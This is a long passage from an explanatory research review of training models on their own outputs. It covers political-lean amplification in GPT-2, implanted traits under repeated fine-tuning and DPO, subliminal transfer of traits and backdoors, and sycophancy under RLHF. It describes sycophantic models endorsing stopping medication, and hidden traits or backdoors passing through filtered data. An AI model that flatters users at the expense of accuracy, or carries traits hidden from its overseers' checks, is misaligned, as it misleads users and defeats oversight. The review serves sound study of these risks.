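Wang and colleagues drew 1,518 articles from Webis-Bias-Flipper-18, a collection of US political news from 2012 to 2018. They took 506 each from outlets that the media-rating organisation AllSides had classed as left, centre and right. They fine-tuned GPT-2 on these articles to produce generation 0. To make the next training set, they cut each original article into blocks of 64 tokens and had the model continue every block for another 64. They trained the next generation on the continuations and repeated the process up to generation 10. They had the model always pick the most likely token so that others could reproduce the results.

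A separate classifier, based on the language model RoBERTa, labelled each generated article as left, centre or right. Wang and colleagues trained it on other articles from the same collection. On human-written articles that were not in its training data, it reached a macro F1 score of 0.92, where 1 means no errors.

| Text | Right-leaning share |
|---|---|
| Human articles, by outlet rating | 33.3% |
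| GPT-2 before fine-tuning | 46.8% |
| Generation 0 | 53.7% |
| Generation 6, the peak | 67.6% |

The right-leaning share levelled off after generation 6. At its peak it was 34 points above the human data, but 20 of those points were present before any model-written text entered the training set, so the loop added about 14. The sampling error for 1,518 articles is far smaller, at a little over one point. The centre-leaning share stayed at about 35% throughout the loop, so left-leaning articles must have almost disappeared by generation 6.

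### Lean scores for broken text

The quality of the text declined as its political lean grew. Wang and colleagues measured quality with a gibberish detector, which rates each sentence from 0 (noise) to 3 (clean). In one example, about the Islamic State, the score fell from 2.58 in generation 0 to 1.24 in generation 10, when the model was mostly repeating "the Iraqi". The perplexity of the same text fell from 6.68 to 4.23, because repetition is easy to predict.

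This makes the classifier's labels harder to trust. Wang and colleagues traced an NBC News article about Donald Trump's immigration policy, which the classifier had confidently labelled left-leaning. It labelled the generation 0 version centre and the generation 4 version right, each with over 99% confidence. By generation 10 the text was mostly the words "the president" repeated, yet the classifier still gave it a 58% probability of being right-leaning. The classifier's score of 0.92 was measured on intact human articles, so it is weak evidence of accuracy on such text.

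Wang and colleagues read the articles and found some support for the labels. "Illegal immigrants" had replaced "undocumented immigrants" by generation 0, and text from generation 4 praised Trump as a man of action. But they describe only a few examples. A stronger check would have people label a random sample from every generation without knowing which generation each text came from.

The training labels are also ratings of outlets, so the classifier learned to recognise text that resembles articles from right-rated outlets, whatever the article argued. Human reviewers removed information that identified outlets and authors, but an outlet's usual topics and style could still identify it.

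Always picking the most likely token probably contributed to both the repetition and the political lean. It can't be the whole explanation, because an earlier version of the paper reports a rightward shift with beam search and nucleus sampling too.

### Amplification without sampling error

Wang and colleagues argue that a bias can grow even when each generation produces unlimited data. They treat the model's weights as the sum of an unbiased part and a biased part, θ_b, and define a *bias projection coefficient*

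c = (θ_b / ‖θ_b‖) · ∇L,

where ∇L is the gradient of the fine-tuning loss, the direction in which the loss rises fastest. Training moves the weights against the gradient, so a negative c means that the next step lengthens the biased part. Intuitively, if the neurons behind a bias also help to predict the new text, training strengthens them.

The condition describes amplification in the weights but does not predict when it will happen. If a model continues training on a very large sample drawn from its own unaltered probabilities, the average gradient is zero, and so is c. For amplification to occur, something else must first skew the text, such as sampling that favors likely tokens.

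Their simulation supplies the skew through *weighted maximum likelihood*. Ordinary maximum likelihood picks the parameters θ that make the data most probable. The weighted version maximises

Σ w_j · log f(x_j; θ),

where f is the model's probability density and w_j is how much example j counts. Wang and colleagues set w_j to the density that the previous model gives the example, so examples that the model already considered likely count more.

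Each example in the simulation was a number between 0 and 1. The pre-training data followed a Beta(3,2) distribution, with a mean of 0.6, and the fine-tuning data followed a Beta(2,2) distribution, symmetric around 0.5. Each round used 100,000 examples, enough to make sampling error negligible. Over ten generations, the fitted distribution moved toward 0.6 and became more peaked, but without the weights it stayed where it was.

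This happens because, with unlimited data, weighted fitting multiplies the density of the data by the weights. The fine-tuning data follows Beta(2,2), which is proportional to x(1 − x), and the weights are the Beta(3,2) density, which is proportional to x²(1 − x), so the first fine-tuned model's density is proportional to x³(1 − x)². Each model then weights its own samples by its own density. This squares the density, giving x⁶(1 − x)⁴ and then x¹²(1 − x)⁸. If values above 0.5 count as right-leaning, their share rises from 50% in the fine-tuning data to 66%, 73% and 81% in the three models.

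Squaring a density and rescaling it has the same effect as sampling at a temperature of 0.5. The simulation therefore confirms that a loop which favours likely outputs can amplify a lean even without sampling error. It is weak evidence about how GPT-2 came to lean right, because ordinary fine-tuning does not weight examples by the model's own probability. It also doesn't distinguish amplification from a loss of variety, because by the tenth generation the standard deviation has fallen from 0.18 to below 0.01 and nearly all outputs are alike.

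### Three remedies and a changed conclusion

Wang and colleagues tested three remedies on the GPT-2 loop:

- *overfitting*, the remedy that Taori and Hashimoto had proposed, with 25 passes over the data instead of five;
- *preservation*, which kept a random 10% of the human articles in each round of training;
- *accumulation*, which kept all earlier datasets.

In the earlier version of the paper, overfitting reduced the rightward shift in the first generations but not in later ones, and it made the text even worse. Preservation and accumulation worked well against the loss of quality and even reduced the lean. In the conference version, Wang, Wu and colleagues (2025) conclude more pessimistically that "bias amplification persists even when model collapse is mitigated".

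The effect of human data on the lean is therefore unclear from this experiment. The calibration bound doesn't help, since the first fine-tuned model was already 20 points from the human data. With 10% human text, δ/α would be 200 points, so the bound sets no limit. Wang and colleagues also warn that preservation and accumulation may fail if the original data are biased, because both keep the model close to those data.

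### Neurons that change along with the lean

If different neurons drive the lean and the loss of quality, the two problems might need different remedies. In the earlier version of their paper, Wang and colleagues compared 66 fine-tuned models, 11 generations from each of six set-ups. For each of 9,216 neurons, they correlated its weight with the share of right-leaning articles. After correcting for the number of tests, they found 553 neurons significantly correlated with the lean and only one with text quality. In the latest version, they report 3,243 neurons linked to the lean and 1,033 linked to quality, with 389 in both sets. They infer that the two problems have distinct mechanisms.

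Two unrelated sets of these sizes would share about 364 neurons by chance, so an overlap of 389 is little evidence of a common cause. But it does not establish separate causes either. A weight that changes steadily over the generations will correlate with anything else that changes steadily, even if it has no influence on it. The number of significant neurons also depends on how noisy each measure is, and a noisy quality score would produce a short list even if many neurons affected quality. The counts changed greatly between versions, which suggests that they are sensitive to the details of the analysis.

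An intervention would be more convincing. The researchers could reset the neurons linked to the lean to their generation 0 values and check whether the lean falls while quality stays the same. They would need to compare this with resetting an equal number of randomly chosen neurons.

### Tweets with different starting leans

Kovač, Perez and colleagues (2025), in *Recursive Training Loops in LLMs*, varied the political lean of the human data, which Wang and colleagues had kept evenly balanced in their main experiment. Kovač and colleagues used tweets that US senators posted in 2021. Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct scored each tweet from 0 (radical left) to 100 (radical right), with 50 as neutral. They then built five datasets in which 0%, 25%, 50%, 75% or 100% of the tweets came from the left-wing half.

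Each chain ran for 20 generations and was repeated with five random seeds. Every generation started from a fresh base model, chosen at random from four models with 1 to 1.7 billion parameters. The model trained on a sample from an accumulated pool of data. Each generation added model-written tweets and new human tweets to this pool.

The average lean generally moved toward neutral. Strongly left-wing and right-wing datasets led to weaker leans. However, a moderate left lean grew stronger, and a moderate right lean turned into a left one. Extreme tweets became rarer and neutral ones more common, while the shares of moderately left and right tweets stayed about the same. When Kovač and colleagues left out the neutral tweets, the shift to the left was more pronounced. This suggests two tendencies, one toward neutral text and another toward the left.

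All of these changes could come from scores moving toward a single point slightly left of 50, much as a chain of learners moves toward its prior. Suppose that point is 45 and the loop moves each score halfway there. These invented scores show how the same movement can be described differently depending on where neutral is.

| Start | End | If neutral is 50 | If neutral is 45 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 32.5 | Reduced | Reduced |
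| 48 | 46.5 | Amplified | Reduced |
| 53 | 49 | Reversed | Reduced |
| 80 | 62.5 | Reduced | Reduced |

A five-point error in the judge's neutral point would thus be enough to create both the amplification and the reversal. Such an error is plausible, since *Investigating Bias in LLM-Based Bias Detection* (2024) found that language models are themselves biased when they judge media bias. The movement from 53 to 49 would still be real if the judge made the same error on every text.

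The direction of the drift depended little on the model. When Kovač and colleagues used the same base model throughout a chain, all four models gave similar results, though the left-leaning tendency was somewhat stronger for Falcon3-1B and weaker for Llama-3.2-1B. The models may share a lean from similar pre-training data, so this similarity does not show that the tweets caused the drift.

### What counts as more biased

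There is no generally agreed neutral point in politics, so a study has to state the baseline it measures lean against. Wang and colleagues treat equal numbers of left, centre and right articles as unbiased, but that balance depends on how AllSides rated American outlets in those years. A researcher in another country might put the centre elsewhere.

Measuring distance from the human data avoids this problem and can lead to the opposite conclusion. In the experiment with tweets, the datasets with the most extreme leans changed the most. Kovač and colleagues call this a reduction in bias, but by Taori and Hashimoto's measure, which counts any gap from the human data, it is the largest amplification. A model meant to represent what senators write has become less accurate, even if a reader who wants neutral text prefers the result. The average also doesn't show how much the scores vary. A set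 of tweets that all score 50 has the same average as one split evenly between 10 and 90, so a developer also needs to track the whole distribution of scores.

### Larger models and other kinds of text

The Wang, Cai and colleagues experiment on users who leave, described earlier, is the closest to a replication in larger models. Llama 2 7B moved to the right even when no group left, so model size alone doesn't prevent such a shift. But that experiment also used news continuations and an automatic classifier, so it may have the same measurement problems as the GPT-2 experiment.

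Neither result predicts which way a current chatbot would drift. Research that Wang and colleagues cite found that ChatGPT and Gemini leaned left when they rated news or answered political questionnaires, so repeated training on their outputs would start from a different lean. Kovač and colleagues used only supervised fine-tuning, so their result doesn't account for preference training, which could change the lean again.

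The mix of training text could also limit how far a drift spreads. Kovač and colleagues trained models on tweets, Reddit posts and Wikipedia paragraphs together, then asked for each kind of text separately. They tested which properties of the human data predicted losses of quality and variety. Only three of the 21 significant relationships linked a property of one kind of text to losses in another. If political lean behaves the same way, a model could drift on news without changing much on other subjects, but they did not measure lean in that experiment. Other researchers have implanted specific beliefs in a model, followed them across generations and mostly found no amplification.

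## Personality traits and beliefs under repeated fine-tuning

Roe, Sanderson and colleagues (2026) tested whether tendencies more specific than political lean would grow. In *Iterative Finetuning is Mostly Idempotent*, they made language models superstitious, hopeless or contemptuous of people, then trained each new model on its predecessor's outputs. An operation is *idempotent* if repeating it changes nothing further. Under imitation training, most traits either persisted, as the term suggests, or faded. Traits reliably grew only under preference training that carried each model's weights over to the next.

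### Seven implanted traits

The researchers implanted each trait by fine-tuning an initial model on a small set of model-written examples. The seven traits were:

- *bliss*, a mystical and effusive tone;
- *lucky*, a superstitious optimism;
- *hopelessness*;
- *misanthropy*;
- *sycophancy*, or uncritical praise of whatever the user says;
- *misalignment*, taught through examples of risky financial advice;
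- *NVIDIA bear*, pessimism about the chipmaker's shares.

The examples were extreme. One for sycophancy praises a user's plan to replace all their books with rocks.

The resulting *seeded model* answered open-ended questions about work, health and everyday decisions. In the main imitation experiments, a fresh copy of the initial model was trained on those answers and then wrote the next set, so only the text could carry the trait forward. GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, scored each model's answers to 12 questions per trait on a scale from 1 to 100.

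Roe and colleagues count a run as amplification if the score in any cycle from the fourth onward is at least 15 points above the seeded model's. A trait that starts at 40 must reach 55. One high score is enough, even if the score drops in the next cycle, so the criterion is fairly lenient. However, it can't detect growth when the seeded model already scores above 85.

### Imitation of chat answers and documents

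In the chat experiments, small changes in the amount of data could turn growth into decay. The "lucky" trait grew past the threshold with 24 seed examples and 30 or 40 answers per cycle, but fell almost to zero by the sixth cycle with 26 seed examples. Larger batches mostly preserved traits. The "bliss" trait stayed at about its starting strength with 250 or 1,000 answers per cycle, and in another set of runs it persisted for at least 20 cycles. The swings in small batches therefore seem to come more from sampling chance than from a steady tendency.

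The document experiments imitated pre-training on web text. Models with 1 to 32 billion parameters continued neutral openings, such as a headline about a teenager winning a science competition, and their successors were trained on the resulting documents. The researchers tested three traits and beliefs, "bliss", "misalignment" and "NVIDIA bear". They found amplification in 12 of 270 trials, or 4.4%. In the examples they highlight, amplification occurred with 30 documents per cycle but not with 50. The 4.4% depends on which data sizes the researchers chose to try, so it is not an estimate of the risk in real training.

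Five of the 12 cases involved the "NVIDIA bear" trait. For that trait, the judge scored general caution, because Roe and colleagues thought a belief about one company was too narrow to survive many cycles. Those five cases therefore don't show that a belief about NVIDIA grew stronger.

### Reruns with new random seeds

The researchers repeated several of the chat runs that had shown amplification, changing only the random seeds. In the settings they highlight, amplification of "lucky" recurred in none of ten reruns, and amplification of sycophancy recurred in five of ten. They also retrained the seeded model itself and repeated the whole chain. The table gives the number of reruns with amplification across all the settings they tried.

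| Trait | Same seeded model | Retrained seeded model |
|---|---|---|
| Hopelessness, fresh start | 20 of 30 | 0 of 30 |
| Hopelessness, continued training | 16 of 30 | 0 of 30 |
| Sycophancy | 5 of 40 | 0 of 40 |
| Bliss | 2 of 40 | 1 of 40 |
| Lucky | 0 of 20 | 0 of 20 |
| NVIDIA bear | 0 of 10 | 0 of 10 |
| All | 43 of 170 | 1 of 170 |

The right-hand column is weaker evidence of fragility than it looks, because the researchers chose the number of seed examples so that the seeded model would just reach a target score. For hopelessness, 14 examples were enough for a score of 5, 16 for 40, and 18 for above 80. A small difference between training runs could therefore determine whether the model acquired the trait at all, and many retrained models never did. Their flat scores show that the trait is hard to implant with so few examples, but provide little evidence about whether it would have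 grown once implanted.

The left-hand column is more relevant to a company that already uses a particular model. Hopelessness accounts for 36 of the column's 43 cases, and without it the rate falls from 25% to 6%. So the growth of most traits was largely due to chance in one run, but a model close to hopelessness became more hopeless in most reruns.

### Why continued DPO is different

The DPO experiments used a different training signal. In each cycle, the preferred answers came from the latest model and the rejected answers from the initial one, so training pushed the model toward its recent behaviour and away from its original behaviour.

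| Training | Start of each cycle | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Imitation of chat answers | Initial model | Mostly persistence or decay |
| Imitation of documents | Initial model | Amplification in 12 of 270 trials |
| Imitation of documents | Previous model | No significant amplification |
| DPO | Initial model | Mostly persistence or decay |
| DPO | Previous model | Strong growth of bliss and lucky, moderate growth of misanthropy, very little of misalignment |

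Continued training on documents produced no growth, so continued training alone does not explain the growth. Combining continued training with DPO does, because each cycle starts where the last one ended and pushes further in the same direction.

A simple calculation shows the effect. Let d be the gap between the latest model and the initial one, for instance in the log-odds that an answer mentions luck. Suppose that one cycle of DPO on answers separated by this gap moves a model by s·d. Then the gap in the next cycle is

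- (1 + s)·d with continued training;
- s·d with a fresh start.

If s is 0.5, a gap of 2 grows to about 15 after five cycles of continued training but shrinks to about 0.06 after five cycles with fresh starts. The starting gap can be too small for a judge to notice. In the lucky and bliss experiments, scores began near the initial model's level and then climbed, in some runs to an extreme.

A fresh start prevents growth only if s is below 1, and nothing in DPO guarantees this. With unlimited data and training run to completion, DPO would give each output x a weight of

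p_start(x) · [p_latest(x) / p_initial(x)]^(1/β),

where p_start is the model at the beginning of the cycle and β sets the penalty for moving away from it. With a fresh start, p_start is the initial model, so s equals 1/β. Roe and colleagues used values of β between 0.025 and 0.4, which would make s between 2.5 and 40. The fresh starts probably worked because training was short, with a low learning rate and usually no more than 160 pairs, each used once. The only fresh-start setting with amplification combined a large dataset with a learning rate that stayed constant, and even there the scores stopped rising after the second cycle. Fresh starts may protect less well in longer training.

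### How closely this resembles real preference training

The design comes close to assuming its result. No user or judge compares the answers, because the latest model's answer counts as the preferred one by definition. Any difference from the initial model can therefore grow, whether or not anyone likes it. The experiment shows that consistently preferring newer outputs can make a trait build up, but not that people prefer them. Misalignment rose only very slightly, so the same pressure doesn't strengthen every trait equally.

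Roe and colleagues describe the set-up as stylised but suggest how it could plausibly arise. A company might keep updating a model on the choices of users who favour optimism or emotional warmth, or who come to prefer whatever the current model does. In a variant closer to comparing successive releases, the rejected answers came from the model two cycles back instead of the initial one. The trait still grew reliably, but the newer answer was again preferred every time.

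In practice, newer answers sometimes lose, which greatly weakens the effect. If the latest model wins a share w of comparisons regardless of the trait, the average push in a short round of training is 2w − 1 times as strong as in the experiment. With w at 55%, it is a tenth as strong. In the example above, s falls from 0.5 to 0.05, and the gap grows from 2 to about 2.6 instead of 15 in five cycles. The push would be stronger if users chose answers because of the trait, as they might with sycophancy.

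Starting again from the initial model also has a drawback that the experiments don't measure. The developer loses the useful results of earlier feedback along with the unwanted ones. Including the earlier feedback in the new round of training would avoid this, but it would also restore some of the pressure that produced the unwanted results.

### Loss of coherence as a brake

When imitation training did amplify a trait, it usually damaged the text. A model with an amplified "lucky" trait wrote almost nothing but lucky emojis, and Llama 3.3 70B with amplified hopelessness repeated "I'm sorry". Roe and colleagues call this trade-off a natural deterrent, because such a damaged model is of little use.

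The judge may also have overstated the growth in these cases. It gave the strings of emojis roughly the maximum score for luckiness, although a model that writes them is no longer holding a superstitious conversation. The right-leaning labels on GPT-2's broken news text raised the same problem.

However, broken text stops the loop only if someone notices it and withdraws the model, and with sycophancy that can fail. Amplified sycophantic answers fell into templates of praise but stayed fluent on the surface, so many would have passed a fluency test. They endorsed plans such as stopping medication or replacing surgery with essential oils.

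Continued DPO partly avoids the trade-off. In most lucky runs, the judge's coherence score stayed high as the trait grew, although in the example the researchers examine closely, the average sentence had become much shorter by the fourth cycle. They also measured the *branching factor*, roughly the number of plausible next tokens at each step. It rose at first, so the model was finding more varied ways to express the trait instead of repeating one. It dropped sharply in the three runs where coherence collapsed, all of which had large datasets and a weak penalty.

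DPO's gentler training may explain much of the difference. Its peak learning rate was a fifteenth of that for imitation, and its penalty kept each model close to the previous one. An imitation model had to relearn the trait in every cycle from as few as 30 answers. Raising the learning rate for DPO made traits grow faster, but coherence suffered, as it had with imitation.

All of these results come from small experiments. Twelve questions cover only a small part of how a trait might appear, and a single model judged all the answers. After the first step, the training text was entirely model-written, and the models came from two families, Qwen and Llama. Using 10 to 100 times as many examples brought little benefit, but pre-training uses vastly more text than that. The contrast between continued and fresh-start DPO is more convincing than any particular rate of amplification because it appeared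 across several traits and many settings.

### Which training stage sets a preference

An October 2026 experiment on opinions helps explain why imitation and preference training behave so differently. In *How Does Post-Training Shape LLM Value Preferences?*, Liu, Xu and colleagues used survey questions on which two groups of Americans gave different majority answers. They fine-tuned three models with 7 to 8 billion parameters on mixtures of the two groups' answers, varying one group's share from 0% to 100% in steps of 10 points. Every model went through SFT first, and some then went through DPO, GRPO (a form of reinforcement learning that compares several sampled answers), or both.

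On questions that the training data covered, every sequence of training methods amplified the imbalance, though sequences that ended in GRPO amplified it least. When the models reasoned before answering, their answers stayed much closer to the proportions in the data. This amplification happened in one training step, so it doesn't contradict the finding that imitation rarely amplifies a trait across generations.

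Liu and colleagues also tried to remove acquired preferences from models. They used SFT to give versions of Llama 3.1 8B different partisan leanings, then trained each version further. A second round of SFT on roughly balanced answers removed the leaning from all of them. DPO on balanced answers left most of it in place, and undoing an extreme leaning with DPO required a clear majority of answers from the opposing party. SFT thus tends to make a model match the proportions in the new data, whatever its earlier preference, while DPO builds on what the model already does. This fits the finding that traits grow under continued DPO but not under continued training on documents.

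The order of training could therefore matter for a self-consuming loop. A preference that DPO strengthens may persist through later feedback, but a developer could probably weaken it with a round of SFT on balanced data. Liu and colleagues did not train any model on its own answers, so this remains a prediction.

### Traits in data that never mention them

In 2025, Cloud, Le and colleagues found that one model can pass a trait to another through data unrelated to that trait. They called this *subliminal learning*. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (Nief, Fu and colleagues, 2026) describes the procedure. Researchers give a *teacher* model a prompt saying that it loves cats, then have it continue sequences of random numbers. They discard any output containing anything other than numbers and separators, and train a *student* model on the rest without the prompt. Afterwards, the student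 may name cats as its favourite animal much more often.

Cloud and colleagues' explanation depends on the student and teacher starting from the same weights. Training the teacher to favor cats in its answers also slightly changes which numbers it writes. When the student adjusts its weights to imitate those numbers, it moves toward the teacher in other respects too. Cloud and colleagues proved that a small enough imitation step, on any data, can't move the student away from the teacher as measured by the teacher's training objective.

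Later experiments mostly confirm that a shared starting model matters, but they do not confirm that it is essential. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) found that preferences for cats, dogs or tigers did not transfer through numbers between the model families OLMo and Qwen. Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026), in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, found some transfer between different models, using small models such as Pythia-160M. When teacher and student came from the same Pythia model, 97% of students showed a stronger preference than every control, and the median gain among them was 35 percentage points. When the models differed in both their initial weights and the order of their training data, the figures were 19% and 0.8 points.

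The method of fine-tuning can also matter. Nief and colleagues mainly used LoRA, which trains a small add-on to the weights instead of the weights themselves. Transfer was weak when the add-on was very small or very large, and it disappeared when they trained all the weights. But Tang and colleagues observed transfer in Pythia-160M while training all its weights, so it does not always depend on LoRA.

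Students often express the trait only in the setting where they learned it. In one of Nief and colleagues' experiments, a student trained with Qwen's standard system prompt, the hidden instructions that precede a conversation, mentioned wolves in 50% of its answers about animals. Without that prompt, it mentioned them in 13%, not far above the original model's 9%. The strength of transfer also varies by trait. *Defence against the dark arts of distillation* (2026) found transfer in all eight tasks it tested, but in summarisation a preference for whales transferred almost completely, while a preference for giraffes did not transfer at all. *Beyond Owls* (2026) reports that more serious behaviour can transfer too, including a hidden backdoor and a tendency to hack in a simulated environment, though this also depended on the precise set-up.

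### Hidden traits over ten generations

Vo, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Slow Decay and Silenced Expression*, tested whether a hidden trait grows when each model is trained on the previous one's outputs. They trained three copies of Qwen2.5-7B to prefer owls, then ran a chain of ten generations from each. In every generation, they trained a fresh copy of the original model only on numbers generated by its predecessor. The initial teachers mentioned owls in all their answers to questions about animals. This share fell to 56% in the first generation, then by about a tenth of its remaining value per generation, reaching 21% in the tenth. The original model never mentioned owls in 300 answers.

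This result agrees with the decay Roe and colleagues found under fresh starts, but it probably overstates how well such traits survive. The researchers chose two of the three teachers because most of their outputs passed the filter. Another teacher mostly wrote words instead of numbers, which left its student little to train on, and that chain lost the trait.

The tenth-generation models kept the owl trait even when they did not express it. When Vo and colleagues removed the standard system prompt, these models mentioned owls in none of 180 answers. But their internal activations, the numbers a model computes while it processes text, still differed from the original model's in the same direction as the teachers' had. Adding each model's difference to the original model's activations made the original mention owls in 19% of answers, even without the prompt.

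### What filters can and can't remove

A filter that looks for mentions of a trait can't stop this kind of transfer, because the text contains none. Even text that contradicts the trait can carry it. In *You Didn't Have to Say It like That* (2026), student models learned from faithful paraphrases written by a model that had a favourite animal. The students' preference for dolphins rose by 19 points when the text had nothing to do with dolphins and by 18 when it contradicted the preference.

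Removing suspicious examples one at a time may not stop a teacher model's preference from passing to its student. Tang and colleagues replaced every number in the training sequences with one drawn at random, preserving only how often the teacher used each number. Training on these sequences still transferred 40% to 92% of the preference in three versions of Pythia-160M, but only 5% to 36% in four OLMo models. At least in Pythia, much of the signal was in how often each number appeared overall, so no single sequence would have looked unusual.

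Restarting each generation from the same model prevents a trait from persisting in the weights, but hidden traits transfer best when teacher and student share a starting model. Starting the student from a different model would reduce this risk but not remove it. Liu and colleagues had politically or religiously slanted versions of Llama 3.1 8B answer ordinary questions in mathematics, general knowledge and common sense. Students from the Llama, Qwen and OLMo families that trained on those answers all moved toward their teachers' preferences.

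Developers can instead test the model that writes the data, as *You Didn't Have to Say It like That* suggests, and record which model wrote which text. The test has to include the prompts the model was trained with, because all three chains in the owl experiment would have passed a test without the system prompt.

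## Sycophancy and training on user approval

The DPO loops that strengthened implanted traits did so partly because they always counted the newer answer as the preferred one. Real users choose for their own reasons, and may favour answers that agree with them. *Sycophancy* is agreeing with or flattering a user at the expense of accuracy or sound judgement. If users rate agreeable answers more highly and a developer trains on those ratings, the next model will agree more often, and users will then rate its answers in the next round. This can happen even if nobody wants false answers, as long as raters slightly prefer, on average, answers that support them.

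Sycophancy takes several forms, and a model can show one without the others. It may abandon a correct answer when a user objects, or adopt the user's side of a political question. It may also comfort and praise a user who needs criticism, or accept a doubtful assumption in a question. A model that gives up a wrong answer after a user corrects it has become more accurate, so changing an answer isn't always a fault.

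### From comparisons to agreement

Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, analyse one round of RLHF, from people's comparisons through the learned reward to the new model's answers. Suppose a user states a false belief, and the initial model agrees with probability p. As in the earlier formula for RLHF, training weights each answer by e^(ηr), where r is its reward and η is the strength of optimisation (1/β in that formula). The probability of agreement then changes by

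p(1 − p)(m₁ − m₀) / [p·m₁ + (1 − p)·m₀],

where m₁ is the average of e^(ηr) over agreeing answers and m₀ is the same average over answers that correct the user. Agreement grows exactly when m₁ is larger than m₀.

For example, suppose the model agrees 20% of the time, and every agreeing answer has a reward 0.5 higher than every correction. With η = 1, agreement rises to 29%. With η = 4, it rises to 65%. A model that starts at 1% reaches only 1.6% with η = 1, because the factor p(1 − p) is small when the model is confident of the right answer.

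The reward gap comes from raters' comparisons between an answer that agrees with the user and one that corrects them. As with the soft-lit pictures, a gap of 0.5 means that raters prefer the agreeing answer 62% of the time. When preferences vary from pair to pair, Shapira and colleagues average the log-odds that the agreeing answer wins. They prove that, if the reward model can fit the preferences and has unlimited data, the learned reward is higher for agreement on average exactly when this mean log-odds is positive.

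Agreeing answers can win most comparisons and still have negative average log-odds. Suppose 90% of agreeing answers each win 60% of their comparisons, and the other 10% each win only 1%. Agreeing answers then win 54% of comparisons overall, but their average log-odds are slightly negative, so very weak optimisation would make the model agree a little less. But at η = 1, agreement would rise from 20% to 25%, because training mostly discards the bad answers and promotes the rest. The average log-odds reliably predict the direction of change only when optimisation is weak.

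Raters might favour agreement because it seems kind, or because they share the user's mistake. Shapira and colleagues conjecture that this bias is stronger when the person who wrote the prompt also rates the answers. They did not test this, but it would matter for chatbots, where users rate the answers to their own questions.

### Tests with public reward models

Shapira and colleagues measured how often rewards favour agreement, using factual questions in which the user suggests an answer or challenges the model's first reply. For each prompt, a language model wrote 64 answers under instructions to agree with the user and 64 under instructions to correct the user. Three public reward models, all trained on human comparisons, scored the answers. Each gave agreeing answers a higher average reward than corrections on roughly 30% to 40% of prompts.

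The reward favoured the correction on most prompts, but the overall effect of training also depends on how large the gaps are and how uncertain the model is on each prompt. The estimate is rough because the two instructions may have produced different styles, and the researchers did not control for length or emotional tone. One of the prompts also asks for the model's favourite colour and suggests blue, so agreeing with it is not really an error.

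The researchers had a different model write several answers to each prompt and kept the one with the highest reward. As the number of candidates grew, agreement rose on prompts where agreeing answers tended to get higher rewards and fell on the others, consistent with the theory. They also compared an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model before and after training with PPO, a common RLHF algorithm. The PPO version was more sycophantic, but this comparison covers only one pair of models.

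### A penalty for agreement

The proposed correction subtracts a penalty from the reward of any answer that agrees with a false belief:

λ = max(0, ln(m₁/m₀)/η).

In the example with a uniform reward gap, the penalty is 0.5, which cancels the gap and keeps agreement at 20%. Shapira and colleagues prove that, among all models no more sycophantic than the initial one, the penalty yields the one closest to what ordinary RLHF would produce. By that measure, it preserves as much of the effect of RLHF as possible.

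The penalty prevents sycophancy from increasing but doesn't reduce what is already in the initial model. To apply it, a developer has to recognise when an answer agrees with a user who is wrong, which is difficult for disputed opinions. A model might also learn to agree in ways that the detector misses. Shapira and colleagues did not test the penalty. They cite a 2024 experiment by Papadatos and Freedman in which a similar penalty reduced sycophancy when a reward model picked the best of several answers.

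### Sycophancy before preference training

Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Blame The Preferences*, argue that most sycophancy is already present before preference training begins. They tested three models whose developers had released versions from successive stages of training: SmolLM3 (3 billion parameters), OLMo 3 (7 billion) and Tülu 3 (8 billion). They used three benchmarks:

- *SycEval* measures how often a model abandons a correct answer to a mathematical or medical question after the user argues for a wrong one.
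- The *Perez* benchmark measures how often it sides with a user's stated opinion, with 50% as the neutral point.
- *ELEPHANT* measures emotional validation, avoidance of direct advice, and acceptance of the user's framing.

The scores in the table are percentages, and higher scores mean more sycophancy. Preference training used DPO for OLMo 3 and Tülu 3, and APO, a related method, for SmolLM3.

| Benchmark | Model | Base | After SFT | After preference training | Final |
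|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SycEval | SmolLM3 | 65.9 | 53.4 | 48.0 | 42.6 |
| SycEval | OLMo 3 | 78.4 | 60.5 | 63.8 | 67.9 |
| SycEval | Tülu 3 | 59.0 | 50.9 | 45.1 | 45.7 |
| Perez | SmolLM3 | 71.4 | 91.8 | 91.8 | 91.7 |
| Perez | OLMo 3 | 71.6 | 79.6 | 81.8 | 93.5 |
| Perez | Tülu 3 | 72.1 | 84.8 | 92.0 | 93.5 |
| ELEPHANT | SmolLM3 | 41.2 | 76.6 | 74.2 | 74.5 |
| ELEPHANT | OLMo 3 | 52.9 | 83.9 | 87.9 | 86.8 |
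| ELEPHANT | Tülu 3 | 47.5 | 74.5 | 73.7 | 74.0 |

After SFT, every score was already at least 92% of its level after preference training. Preference training raised the score in four of the nine comparisons, by 4.2 points on average. Three of these increases were in OLMo 3, whose score rose on every benchmark. The largest increase after SFT, 11.7 points on the Perez benchmark, came after OLMo 3's preference training, in a stage that rewards answers a program can check.

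The ELEPHANT results are the clearest evidence that SFT can create sycophancy. For example, SmolLM3's base model emotionally validated the user in 22% of its answers to requests for advice, close to the 19% for human answers, but the SFT version did so in 80%. On SycEval, though, the base models had the highest sycophancy scores. A base model that changes its answer may be repeating what the prompt suggests, which isn't flattery in the usual sense.

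The ELEPHANT averages, which changed little, also leave out some large effects of preference training because they combine only four of the benchmark's seven measures of open-ended answers. One omitted measure is how often a model avoids giving direct advice to people who describe a conflict in which others judged them to be at fault. DPO raised this rate by 18 points in OLMo 3 and 16 in Tülu 3. Another is how often a model accepts the person's framing of the conflict. DPO lowered this rate by 17 points in OLMo 3.

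Yang and colleagues also searched the training data for a source of sycophancy. They found a direction in each model's internal activations that separates agreement with a user's opinion from disagreement, and measured how strongly each dataset activated it. SFT and preference data scored about the same on average, but the models were trained on 7 to 43 times as many SFT examples as preference pairs. The four highest-scoring datasets for each model were all SFT datasets.

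This is weaker evidence than the benchmarks. OLMo 3's top-scoring dataset consists of school mathematics problems, so the direction probably responds to names and friendly wording as well as to sycophancy. The number of examples is also a poor measure of influence, since preference pairs and SFT examples train the model differently.

### Where the two papers conflict

Shapira and colleagues study when optimisation changes the rate of agreement, while Yang and colleagues measure how much of the final rate existed beforehand, so their findings can both be right. The formula allows preference training to reduce sycophancy when rewards favour correction, as happened on SycEval for two of the three models. Yang and colleagues also found that, for all three models, the preferred answers in the preference data activated the sycophancy direction more on average than the rejected ones. This is consistent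 with a reward for agreement, but it is uncertain because the direction also responds to friendly wording.

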